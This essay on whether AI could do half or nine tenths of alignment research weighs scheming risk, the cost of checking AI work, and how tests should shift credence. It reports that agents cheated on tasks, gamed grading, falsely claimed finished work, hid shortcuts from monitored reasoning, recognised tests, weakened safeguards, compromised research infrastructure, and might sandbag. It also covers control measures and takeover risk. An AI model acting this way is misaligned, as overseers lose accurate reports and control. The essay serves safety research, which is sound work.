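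Soares was about 85 percent confident in this difficulty, based on imagining many ways training could go wrong and the replies an opponent could make to each. Karnofsky did not think this was enough reason to defer to him. He thought that a realistic amount of training might teach an AI to avoid obviously terrible actions, and that an AI could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective. A later reviewer of the discussion thought neither side had a decisive case, but objected that Karnofsky was partly relying on the imitation being poor, when it might be either too good to be safe or too bad to be useful, with nothing in between.

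Karnofsky also proposed a test, under which Soares should become less confident if an AI trained by roughly the methods of 2023 became the main contributor to a paper as impressive as the weaker ones on a list of notable alignment work. The paper would have to show that the AI had grappled with the problem itself and had not just used a trick. Soares doubted that they would agree on which papers qualified.

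The agents of 2026 have not clearly passed this test. They beat specialists' first attempts at fixing known faults in models, but people supplied the benchmarks, and the reviewer gave their paper on personas a clear rejection. They were also trained differently from Karnofsky's hypothetical model. Companies now use far more than ten episodes of reinforcement learning, and much of it rewards results. Karnofsky and Soares agreed that rewarding ambitious results would push AI towards instrumental subgoals and teach it to avoid only the bad actions its overseers could catch. Real training is therefore closer to the case they both feared.

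### Replies to the premises

The first premise depends on what good research requires. One form of the argument, which Carlsmith calls "if science then scheming", holds that an AI doing serious science has to reflect on itself and ask what it really wants, and will then decide to disempower people because its wishes differ from theirs. He points out that this implies strong predictions about all of science, not only alignment. If AI systems make major discoveries in biology or physics without scheming, it becomes harder to argue that alignment is an exception.

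Evan Hubinger questioned the link between intelligence and danger when McKenzie interviewed him. He argued that a model can be very powerful at prediction without having goals, and took GPT-3 as evidence that not every intelligent system behaves like a coherent agent. Such a model could safely write alignment research, but it was hard to be sure that it was only predicting, because training might produce a system that looks like a predictor but pursues its own aims. His argument is less useful now because a research agent has to make and carry out plans, and its developers have trained it to do so.

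An agent can lack some of the properties that make agents dangerous. Kwa argues in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that agency is a collection of properties that can exist separately, and that the first human-level AI probably won't have all of them. Carlsmith similarly suggests that alignment research can serve a long-term goal without any individual AI having one. An agent could run an interpretability experiment with the goal of finishing that day's task well, and it may not need to know much about the company or the world. A commenter replying to Kwa suspected that most of these properties come from a single core that any truly general intelligence must have. Even if Kwa is right, companies have a commercial reason to combine the properties, because customers want agents that can plan and work independently for days.

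Alignment research also requires AI to reason about subjects such as human psychology, game theory and computer security, which would help it manipulate people or escape. Carlsmith accepts that this makes alignment riskier to automate than narrower sciences. But the training data of today's models already covers these subjects, so he thinks the additional risk is worth taking.

Others accept that a very capable AI would be dangerous and look for an earlier one that isn't. Ethan Perez told McKenzie that nobody knew whether AI would become useful or deceptive first. The models of 2022 could discuss deception competently without being deceptive themselves. He recommended building tools that would let researchers plug in stronger models as they arrived. Richard Ngo saw using AI to align later AI as the default path rather than a plan, so his main question was which alignment methods would help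 most along the way. He was unsure how dangerous the first AI with superhuman research ability would be, but tended to expect it to seek power much less than people do.

Ryan Greenblatt thinks a system only just capable enough to take over alignment research may be much easier to align than a superintelligence. One objection is that nobody knows how to give any AI, weak or strong, exactly the goals they choose. But people can tolerate far more mistakes with the weaker system, because it would struggle to gather enough money, computing power and allies to become a major power by itself, and they would have time to notice a failure and try again.

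### How long the useful period might last

The "sweet spot" that Carlsmith describes in *AI for AI safety* lasts only while AI cannot disempower humanity. But AI that could disempower humanity might still not scheme. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first systems to match top alignment researchers won't scheme by default, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble current models, which he thought in 2025 were very unlikely to be scheming.

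Greenblatt found it plausible that AI would be very helpful for safety work for more than six months to a year before the situation became critical. He thought the period when AI could do all the safety research but was not yet scheming might also be significant, though he did not estimate its length. Cotra's optimism about the plan depends on a gap of at least about six months to a year.

A short period could be enough if AI labour is plentiful. Greenblatt imagined a company with AI systems that outperform the best human experts at safety research and try to do it well even when nobody can check the result. Together the systems do about three million years of work per calendar year, and each copy runs 50 times as fast as a person. If the company spends a fifth of its resources on alignment, in two months it gets the equivalent of 10,000 people working for eight years. The 600 or so people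 in technical AI safety would need more than 130 years to do as much.

Greenblatt's opponent in the debate objected that he had assumed the problem away by starting with aligned systems. Greenblatt answered that the example at least showed where the difficulty lay, because if such systems would probably be enough, people need to align an AI of roughly human ability, not a superintelligence. He put the chance that systems of this kind would scheme at about 40 percent if companies did only the alignment work that made commercial sense, and he thought more research of the ordinary kind could lower it.

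The same opponent doubted that the extra labour would help safety as much as capabilities, and expected safety to fall further behind unless progress stopped. Finnveden had a similar worry in *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, where he wrote that nobody knew whether helpful or dangerous abilities would come first. He also wrote that once AI made alignment research more than three times as fast, superintelligence would be only months or years away unless people deliberately slowed down. A threefold speedup requires delegating at least two thirds of the work, so a laboratory would probably delegate half before this dangerous period began and nine tenths only during it.

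### Whether AI that doubles the pace is already dangerous

In an online exchange around 2025, Thomas Kwa argued that AI would speed up research a lot before it posed a significant risk. He thought the evidence had mostly ruled out the opposite order. Another participant thought the opposite order was more likely than not, and that the harmlessness of existing models was no evidence of how a model good enough to double the pace of research on aligning superintelligence would behave.

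Kwa answered that AI was improving faster at programming and mathematics than it was getting worse in its behaviour or better at covert sabotage. He thought a model would become seriously dangerous before it doubled the pace only if both its misbehaviour and its ability to sabotage jumped suddenly. He admitted that tests of alignment were poor, and that companies might soon build models that reason in a form people can't read. He would change his mind if AI's research judgement stopped improving while its misbehaviour became more frequent or serious.

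The first of those conditions has not been met, because leading models have kept improving quickly on *TasteVal*. METR's central estimates also imply that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by about 80 percent. The company's AI has not caused a disaster, and METR judged the risk of catastrophe from its July models to be low.

This supports Kwa, but it doesn't fully answer the other participant, who was talking about alignment research that would matter for a superintelligence. Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up that research. Dangerous abilities have grown too, as OpenAI's security measures for its Astra model suggest. The result also depends on the size of the speedup, since AI that doubles the pace of research might be safe even if AI that raises it tenfold is not.

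### Unable, unwilling, and known to be safe

A laboratory can rely on a model's inability to cause a catastrophe or on its unwillingness to cause one. Inability becomes a weaker safeguard as the model improves, unless security improves too. Unwillingness could last through many generations of models but is harder to establish. Even a test of ability depends partly on the model's motives, because a model could fail on purpose. For this reason, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

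A model can also be safe without anyone being able to show that it is. A careful laboratory would then have to treat it as a possible schemer and lose much of its help. Carlsmith finds the prospect of using such a model frightening and would prefer to slow down. If a laboratory did use one, he would want strong checks on its work, ways to stop it from withholding its best ideas, and security to prevent its escape. He would also want the laboratory to treat this as temporary and use the results to rule out scheming in later models.

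Redwood Research describes options between full distrust and full trust. For example, a laboratory could trust AI with some tasks, while people do the others themselves or check the AI's work on them as if it were an enemy. For a laboratory that is starting to rely on AI fully, Redwood Research recommends a system not much more capable than top human experts, because a weaker system is less likely to scheme and easier to control. Such a system might still work more than 30 times as fast as a person.

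The table shows how these choices could affect the delegated share. It uses the same invented field as before, where 80 percent of pre-AI hours went into experimental projects and 20 percent into conceptual work. The AI is assumed to have the skill for everything it receives.

| What the laboratory knows | What it delegates | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|
| The AI could not cause a catastrophe, but cannot do conceptual work | Experimental projects, except choosing questions and judging results | 72% |
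| The AI could cause a catastrophe, and might | Coding, experiments and data analysis, which people can check | 48% |
| The AI could cause a catastrophe, but very probably would not | Nearly all experimental work and most conceptual work | 90% or more |

The first row shows roughly the share of the research that Soares's argument would leave for AI to do, which is well above half. The share in the second row is lower, although the AI is more capable, because a scheming AI could slant a literature review or a paper in ways that are hard to notice. A laboratory in that position might do better to use an older, weaker model for much of the work. To delegate nine tenths of the research, it needs either good evidence that a capable AI is unwilling to do harm or a weak AI that is good at conceptual research.

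Distrust also slows the work. Suppose a laboratory delegates 90 percent of its research to an AI that works instantly, and people spend 12 minutes checking each hour of delegated work. Every 100 hours of research then takes people 28 hours, so the work goes 3.6 times as fast, instead of the ten times it would reach without checking. The laboratory would get the same speedup by delegating 72 percent to a model that needed no checking.

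A far more pessimistic forum commenter argued that, for the hardest kind of thinking, building a safe AI that could do a given number of hours of work within 20 years would take people at least as many hours of equally hard thinking. Delegating such work would then save people no time. The reply was that reviewing research often takes much less time than doing it. The commenter also seems to ignore that people can build a system once and run many copies.

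### What current models have and have not shown

Useful research agents now exist, and so far they have not tried to take over. This is strong evidence against the idea that any real contribution to alignment research requires a dangerous AI, but much weaker evidence against Soares's argument. His first premise is about insights that take the field in a new direction, while the agents' clearest successes were on problems where results could be scored.

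Several companies and institutes have tested directly for sabotage. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed case in four frontier models. In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not interfere with safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These results fit Perez's hope that useful AI would arrive before deceptive AI.

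Other kinds of bad behaviour persist. Anthropic's agents still cheated occasionally, and OpenAI has reported agents that compromised its research infrastructure and others that weakened its safeguards. An agent that has learned to get a high score by any means might disable a monitor simply because it is in the way. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano worries about training that rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people.

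Much of the evidence on agents' motives comes from what they write while reasoning, which can easily become misleading. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had become much more honest. Google does not normally penalise a model's reasoning, but another developer might, deliberately or by mistake.

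Models can also detect that they are being tested. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. This makes a good result much weaker evidence that a model is honest. Suppose a new model has a 40 percent chance of scheming, as in Greenblatt's estimate, and an honest model always passes the test. A pass lowers the probability of scheming to about 3 percent if the test catches 95 percent of scheming models, but only to 25 percent if half of them recognise the test and pass.

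Rare sabotage would be hard to detect even in a model that behaved the same way in tests and in real work. If the model sabotaged nothing in 1,000 independent trials, its true sabotage rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a laboratory that ran the model 100,000 times could face about 300 acts of sabotage.

Results for Argon or Claude carry over to later models only as far as those models resemble them. A successor may be trained differently, pursue longer-term goals or recognise tests more reliably. It may also have a real chance to seize power, which nobody can safely offer a model as a test. Carlsmith replies that people often make good predictions about situations they have never tested. For example, before he hands his friend Bob a knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. But that confidence rests on long experience of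 Bob and of people like him, and a laboratory may have only a few weeks' experience with a new model.

Christiano's warnings are mostly about these later models. He opened his Hinton Lectures in November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can no longer stop them. Days later, he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers did not slow down.

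These are one expert's judgements, but they imply that the useful period for delegation could be very short. Christiano doesn't reject delegating alignment research to AI. According to Patel's summary, he thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while rapidly becoming more capable, when tests of earlier models would be least reliable.

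## Whether people can check what AI researchers produce

An AI system can get research wrong without trying to sabotage it, so a laboratory has to check the work before relying on it. Checking takes some of the human time that delegation was supposed to save. On some questions, people may be unable to tell good work from bad however long they spend.

### What checking costs

Suppose AI does a share p of the hours instantly and a person reviews all of it. Let r be the time the review takes, as a fraction of the time the person would have needed to do the work. For each hour of research before AI, people now spend

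human time = (1 − p) + p × r

and the speedup is 1 divided by that amount. If r is 0.3, delegating 90 percent leaves 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37 of an hour, so research goes 2.7 times as fast instead of ten. Delegating 50 percent makes it 1.5 times as fast instead of twice.

| Review time (r) | Speedup at 50% | Speedup at 90% | Speedup at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
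| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is Amdahl's law with 1/r in place of the AI's speed, so the speedup can't exceed 1/r, however much work is delegated. Mistakes reduce the speedup further. If r is 0.3 and people also have to redo a tenth of the delegated work, the speedup with 90 percent of the work delegated falls from 2.7 to 2.2.

Nobody appears to have measured r for alignment research, and it must vary widely. In Anthropic's August experiment, the agents produced 1,601 methods for fixing faults in models, each with a short paper that a person could read instead of rerunning the code. One researcher would need 20 working weeks to read them all at half an hour each. But the benchmarks had already ranked the methods, so people could focus on the best ones for each of the ten faults, and r was close to zero.

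At the other extreme, a commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) avoids using language models for mathematics and unusual algorithms. The models' output looks right so often that finding and fixing the mistakes seems to take the commenter longer than doing the work from scratch, which would put r above one.

The average r therefore rises as a laboratory delegates harder work. The next table uses the earlier invented field, in which experimental projects take 80 percent of the hours and conceptual work takes 20 percent. The assumed values of r are 0.05 for coding, experiments and data analysis, 0.2 for reading and writing, and 0.7 for everything harder.

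| What AI does | Delegated share | Speedup without checking | Speedup with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, experiments, data analysis | 48% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Also reading and writing | 72% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Also most of the harder work | 90% | 10 | 3.4 |

Without checking, going from 72 to 90 percent would almost triple the pace. With checking, it adds about a fifth.

AI can do some of the checking too. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents in the July incident, first in test environments built by hand and then with an automated method based on the auditing tool Petri. The automated method needed only a general description of each behaviour, though it used a lot of computing power. Methods like this could greatly reduce r, but these researchers knew what to describe because the incident had already happened. They found that today's alignment tests don't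 cover most of the behaviours involved, and concluded that researchers are not good at anticipating which behaviours will cause real incidents.

### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this sort of oversight could be catastrophic. They imagine a chain of AI systems in which each one helps people to align its successor. They set aside sabotage, and also the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next system, because then the laboratory at least knows that it has failed. They are concerned with a laboratory that has failed and believes it has succeeded. Their argument has four steps:

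1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. The laboratory needs an estimate that is accurate and that also shows low risk.
2. Producing the estimate involves hard-to-supervise tasks. Two of the most important are deciding how much a proxy, such as an honesty test, reveals about real behaviour, and combining many results that may share the same weaknesses.
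3. An AI that learns from people's flawed judgement on these tasks will make systematic errors, and human reviewers are likely to miss them.
4. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the errors. In alignment, the laboratory might release a dangerous system first.

They conclude that AI systems must do these tasks reliably the first time, and that training them to win human approval can't achieve this.

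People make such errors too, but the paper gives five reasons why AI errors would be harder to spot. The first, optimisation pressure, is that developers train AI to produce work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones the judges miss. AI also makes mistakes no person would, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise an AI-written test as a test from clues that no reviewer would check.

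The other three reasons concern the body of research as a whole. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors are more alike than different people's errors. They produce so much that reviewers have to hurry, and a safety assessment may rest on more studies than anyone can compare. Finally, aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

Some of these reasons have more support than others. AI systems already produce similar research. In the August experiment, the agents settled on one technique for power seeking, much as they did for sycophancy. Of their methods, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also reports that the monitor that approved the methods was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents.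 The monitor could therefore have missed a trick that the agents did not recognise as cheating, although the hidden benchmarks separately checked whether the methods worked. The prediction about arguments that people can't follow is more speculative, since researchers could still understand everything that Anthropic's April agents proposed.

Plenty of evidence shows that AI systems misreport their work, but it mostly concerns errors that people caught, since errors nobody notices can't be counted. Bowkis and colleagues cite April tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples.

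The problem could grow if agents also design the measures of success. People invented the "performance gap recovered" score that Anthropic's agents improved in April. If an agent invents the next such score and it has a subtle flaw, the flaw will affect every study that uses it.

### Ten results that share an assumption

Even if every study is sound, people can combine the results wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next system is not scheming but all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

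Suppose the laboratory starts with a 40 percent probability that the system is scheming, as in Greenblatt's estimate. An honest system always gets a reassuring result, and a scheming one does in half of the studies if the theory behind them is right. If the ten results are independent, a scheming system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing every study, so ten reassuring papers lower the probability of scheming to 0.07 percent.

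Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes every study. A scheming system would then pass all ten about 10 percent of the time, and the probability of scheming after ten reassuring papers would be 6.3 percent. A laboratory that treated the papers as independent would underestimate this probability almost a hundredfold, even though none of the papers contains a mistake beyond the assumption they share.

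AI makes it easy to produce more papers of the same kind, but in this case they hardly help. The probability is 7.9 percent after five papers, 6.3 percent after ten, and above 6.2 percent even after a thousand. If the laboratory instead did enough work on the theory to halve the chance that it is wrong, ten papers would lower the probability to 3.3 percent.

Safety engineers in other industries draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on one another, and a laboratory could do the same, but only for assumptions it has noticed. It could ask an agent to pick out a few decisive papers, but then it would have to trust the agent's choice. An assumption can also suddenly become false. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that relied on systems being unable to do so fails at once.

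A commenter on the forum summary by Bowkis and colleagues compares this with the pricing of bundled loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how likely the loans were to default together using data from years when house prices had only risen. Each model looked reasonable, but the combined position was disastrous once prices fell. Testing the models on held-back data would probably not have revealed the problem, because the analysts had chosen all the data within the same framework.

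### Whether AI research would be worse than human research

Human alignment researchers also rely on proxies, share assumptions and have no safe way to test a superintelligence. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, therefore thinks AI agents should be compared with the people they would replace. He argues that relying on AI agents is no worse than relying on people if the agents work about as earnestly and are no more inclined to flatter.

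This is a fair standard, but meeting it for each agent is not enough. Several hundred researchers who disagree with one another will make a wider variety of mistakes than thousands of copies of one model, even if each copy is as good as the average researcher. A laboratory could use models from different companies, though these models are trained on much of the same data. No study appears to have compared how many errors remain undetected after review in human and AI alignment research.

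People might also protect themselves by trusting AI research less. Another commenter on the Bowkis and colleagues summary expects researchers to know that some AI work is bad, but not which, and so to change their minds less because of it. Millions of AI papers might then change their views only as much as thousands of human ones. The main loss would be in productivity, and people would not become badly overconfident.

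That seems likely for a cautious laboratory, but a general discount doesn't correct for a shared error. In the example above, a laboratory that counted the ten papers as only five independent ones would put the probability of scheming at 2 percent, still less than a third of the true figure. A laboratory under pressure from competitors may not apply even that discount.

Leike's main reply has been that judging research is easier than producing it. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* describes a measurement of the gap between the flaws a model could recognise in its own answers and those it mentioned when asked for criticism. The gap was surprisingly small, and his colleagues then struggled to find tasks that clearly showed a large one. Encouragingly, the models of that time mostly reported the flaws they could recognise. But this doesn't help with flaws that neither the model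 nor the person recognises, and it may not hold for much more capable models.

More recent evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues could check their agents' ideas quickly, but the safety researchers who rated proposals for *TASTE* barely agreed with each other at first. Clymer gives a similar example from 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated how suddenly AI would become powerful. Both made reasonable points, and he recalls how confused people were about who was right. Judging research seems much easier than producing it when an experiment can settle the question, but only a little easier otherwise.

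Carlsmith's comparison with biology and physics supports the optimistic view for empirical work. He adds that companies that want AI to cure diseases will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems. Bowkis and colleagues reply that physics corrects its errors because physicists can test their ideas. Psychology, where it is harder to confirm an idea with confidence, has a worse record.

Like Bowkis and colleagues, Carlsmith worries about how well people can judge an overall safety case. They disagree mainly about the experiments that go into it. Carlsmith expects further experiments to expose most mistakes of interpretation, while Bowkis and colleagues expect some to remain hidden in small decisions about what to test and how to present the results. Nobody has yet built a full safety case mainly from research done by AI systems and then tested whether it was right.

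### Training AI on work that people can grade

If people can't grade the hardest research, they could train AI on easier work that they can grade and hope that the habits it learns generalise. Critics object that people want AI's help with alignment because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI that learns from their grades may only repeat their mistakes.

Clymer answers that people can grade how an AI reasons without knowing the right conclusion. He would give agents questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions like whether guns should be legal. The graders would score how an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways, let them debate, and ask them questions such as whether to release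 a new model. The developers would also test whether the agents could rediscover research withheld from their training.

He admits that an agent could pass this training by learning to make its reasoning look good to people, an approach that would fail once people could no longer follow the reasoning. His proposal works only if the agents are not badly misaligned at the start and can keep one another honest as the work gets harder. One critic expects the agents to have unsettled goals, somewhere between honest effort and scheming, so that a group of them would drift unpredictably. Another points out that an agent may recognise which work people can grade. Preventing this would mean withholding so much knowledge that the agent might not be much use as a researcher.

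Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training an AI on tasks people can check may not prepare it for tasks that are hard to check. For example, developers who want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The AI could become excellent at this and still learn only what those tests measure. AI's skill at writing doesn't show that its abilities extend to hard-to-supervise work either, because people can judge writing well enough to train AI on it directly. To find out whether the training carried over, developers need either a way to judge the hard task or a theory that reliably predicts how AI generalises, and they currently have neither.

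Scalable oversight is meant to help people judge research they can't reliably evaluate on their own. Many of its methods, including debate, break a hard question into smaller ones, which helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But some parts will still be hard, such as judging how well results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to the next frontier model. The answers must also be put back together. Debate was designed for claims that follow from a chain of logical steps, whereas a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another.

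As one remedy, the paper proposes condensing the research. An agent would replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies, and developers would score the studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People could then check these few studies properly, which would take less time and leave fewer connections to consider. This is still only a proposal, and if the original papers shared a false assumption, the condensed studies could preserve it.

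Researchers can test such methods by measuring whether they help non-experts reach the same answers as experts, but this does not show how well the methods work on questions that experts cannot answer.

Mathematical proof can't replace this kind of judgement in general. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), deciding whether a simple type of neural network satisfies an alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for all large networks. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable, which means no procedure can always give the right answer. Proofs about particular systems or narrow properties may still be possible, but people would still have to decide whether the proven property was the right one.

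### Where the limit falls

Checking the work is not much of an obstacle to delegating half of alignment research. Most of that half is coding, experiments and data analysis, where mistakes often show up quickly and review takes little effort. Some errors will get through, as they do in human research, but people would still interpret the results and could repeat the important experiments.

When nine tenths of the research is delegated, the time people spend checking it limits the speedup more than the share delegated does. If people review all the delegated work and r is 0.3, or 18 minutes of review for each hour's worth of work, a laboratory gets less than a threefold speedup. To make research five times as fast, people would have to spend less than seven minutes reviewing each hour's worth. That looks achievable for experiments with good benchmarks, but unrealistic for conceptual work unless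 scalable oversight improves a lot.

The final judgement of whether a system is safe takes so little time that a laboratory could delegate 99 percent of the hours and still leave that decision to a person. But the person would be relying on proxies that AI had chosen, papers it had selected and summaries it had written. The limit on delegation therefore applies to both the final judgement and the earlier ones it depends on, such as whether the tests measure the right thing and which results share an assumption. These judgements might take a few percent of the hours in an experimental team and far more in a theoretical one.

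A participant in the discussion of *Automation collapse* said that there were no well-developed arguments that people could recognise correct automated safety work. They suggested that such an argument, if found, might also work for a more limited scheme in which people defined more of the structure. A laboratory might then need less automation than it had planned.

The alternative is to accept AI's judgement without checking it. This demands much more of an AI than speeding up research does. As one commenter on Clymer's essay points out, an AI that is worse than people in some ways can still save them a lot of time, but an AI that they defer to has to be fully competitive with them. Redwood Research sets out what full deference would require:

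- The AI is not scheming, and nobody has tampered with its training or can take control of it with malicious inputs.
- Its behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour in real work, including work that people can't check.
- Its judgement on confusing, open-ended questions is about as good as that of top human experts, and it applies that judgement in earnest.
- It stays aligned while doing the equivalent of decades of human work, or can at least extend the period over which it does.

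A Redwood Research author hopes for a "basin of good deference", in which an AI that is imperfect but good enough at the start makes its successors wiser and better aligned, so that errors shrink from one generation to the next. The author tentatively estimates that AI systems with a good starting point would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month over outside dangers such as rival AI projects. But the author is unsure how the basin would work or how hard it would be to reach, and expects that a laboratory in a hurry would not know whether it had met the conditions for reaching it.

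A laboratory that deferred to AI on only some tasks might accept an agent's experimental results after a long record of successful replications, while people still decided what the results implied for safety. No comparable record exists for judgements about whether a more capable system is safe. People would have to decide that AI was ready to make those judgements before seeing how they turned out.

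## Which observations should change one's credence in 50 or 90 percent

New results should change the probability, or credence, that a person assigns to claims about how much alignment research AI could do. Some results should change it far more than others, but no single study will settle the question.

### Two hypotheses

- **The 50 percent hypothesis:** non-dangerous AI can do at least half of alignment research.
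- **The 90 percent hypothesis:** non-dangerous AI can do at least nine tenths of alignment research.

Both percentages are shares of pre-AI human hours, added up over the whole field. The AI may be a current or future system. Its work counts only if it is as good as the work it replaces and people have enough reason to trust its quality that they can use it.

An AI that can do 90 percent of the research can also do 50 percent, so credence in the 90 percent hypothesis can't be higher than credence in the 50 percent hypothesis.

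Whether AI could do 50 or 90 percent of alignment research also depends on which research is counted. In the comments on Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research*, one reader suggested that AI that can do week-long machine-learning tasks, but has no interesting ideas, could make safety work five to ten times as fast. Another replied that such tasks would have to make up more than 90 percent of the work, because people also lose time communicating with the AI and dealing with its mistakes. The second reader thought that "real alignment" requires a deep understanding of intelligence and agency, and that such tasks probably don't make up more than 90 percent of the work needed to achieve it.

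Two readers could agree about every test of AI's abilities and still disagree about the hypotheses, because they count different research. The hypotheses here cover the research that the field would have done without AI. A reader who thinks the field works mostly on the wrong problems should instead count the hours it would take to align a superintelligence, and should give more weight to tests of conceptual work.

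### How much a result should count

A result is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the hypothesis is true / chance if it is false

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 60 percent means odds of 1.5. Even an impressive-looking result should not change one's credence if its likelihood ratio is 1, meaning the result is equally probable whether the claim is true or false.

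Suppose someone is considering two tests. In one, agents compete with experienced researchers on new alignment problems that a computer can score. In the other, judges compare conceptual papers by agents and by experts without knowing who wrote them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| How much AI can do | Starting probability | Chance that agents do well on scored problems | Chance that agents do well on conceptual papers |
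|---|---|---|---|
| Under half | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| Half to nine tenths | 40% | 90% | 15% |
| Nine tenths or more | 20% | 90% | 60% |

The person starts with a credence of 60 percent in the 50 percent hypothesis and 20 percent in the 90 percent hypothesis. If the agents do well on the scored problems, the likelihood ratio for the 50 percent hypothesis is 0.9/0.3, or 3. The odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the credence rises to 82 percent.

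Credence in the 90 percent hypothesis rises much less, from 20 to 27 percent. If the hypothesis is false, AI can do either under half of the research or between half and nine tenths, which the person considers equally likely. The chance of success is then the average of 30 and 90 percent, or 60 percent, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The rise comes entirely from "under half" becoming less likely. If AI can do at least half of the research, the chance that it can do nine tenths stays at one in three, because agents would do well on scored problems whether or not they could do conceptual work.

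| Result | Credence in 50 percent | Credence in 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Before either test | 60% | 20% |
| Agents do well on scored problems | 82% | 27% |
| Agents do badly on scored problems | 18% | 6% |
| Agents do well on conceptual papers | 90% | 60% |
| Agents do badly on conceptual papers | 53% | 10% |

Each row after the first assumes the person has seen only that result. Failure on the scored problems would damage both hypotheses, so easy tests are worth running once. But agents have already passed several easy tests, and a person who has taken this into account should expect another pass and learn little from it.

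People should write down the chances before they see the result, because afterwards it is easy to decide that one expected it all along.

### Which tests separate the hypotheses best

This table ranks seven kinds of observation by how much they could reveal about the 90 percent hypothesis, which is harder to test than the 50 percent one. The ranking is a matter of judgement.

| Observation | Effect of a good result | Effect of a bad result |
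|---|---|---|
| Blind-judged conceptual papers | Raises both a lot | Lowers 90 percent a lot, 50 percent a little |
| Rediscovery of withheld alignment results | Raises both, if the results include conceptual ones | Lowers 90 percent somewhat |
| Controlled trials with alignment researchers | Raises 50 percent a lot if hours halve, and 90 percent if they fall tenfold | Lowers both somewhat |
| Checks for scheming in models at the useful level | Raises both a little | Lowers 90 percent a lot, 50 percent less |
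| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Raises 90 percent somewhat | Lowers 90 percent somewhat |
| Transfer to production models | Raises 50 percent somewhat | Lowers both somewhat |
| Further tests on crisp benchmarks | Raises both very little | Lowers both a lot |

### Tests of conceptual work

In a blind test, AI agents and experienced researchers would write papers on the same conceptual questions, such as how to define deceptive alignment. Someone would have to rewrite all the papers in one style, because judges might otherwise recognise the AI's prose. The judges would then compare the rewritten papers in pairs.

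The 2026 experiments leave this question open. Kirgis and colleagues had experts review whole papers written by AI agents, but the reviewers knew this, and the papers addressed experimental questions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* covers only faults that already have benchmarks, which it contrasts with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

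Noisy judges could make weak AI papers look as good as human ones. The researchers who rated proposals for *TASTE* agreed only 53 percent of the time at first. If each judge independently picks the better of two papers with the same probability, that level of agreement means each is right about 62 percent of the time. An AI whose papers were always worse would still win 38 percent of its comparisons. In a contest of 20 pairs, it would win or tie nearly one time in five. The organisers could guard against this by including human papers known to be weak and checking that the judges rank them low.

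Clymer's proposal relies less on judges because it uses research whose value people already know. Developers would withhold the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 from a model's training, then see how much of it agents could discover. He also suggests withholding all data from after 2020 and testing whether agents can forecast events better than people and find the main results in other major fields. Rediscovering only experimental findings would mostly support the 50 percent hypothesis. The 90 percent hypothesis would gain support if the agents also came up with the ideas behind the experiments, such as using a weak model to stand in for a human supervisor.

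The test would be difficult to run well. Developers would also have to remove later papers and blog posts that discuss the withheld results. A model trained only on text from 2020 or earlier might fail because it lacked background knowledge, such as the existence of ChatGPT. It might also make different but equally good discoveries.

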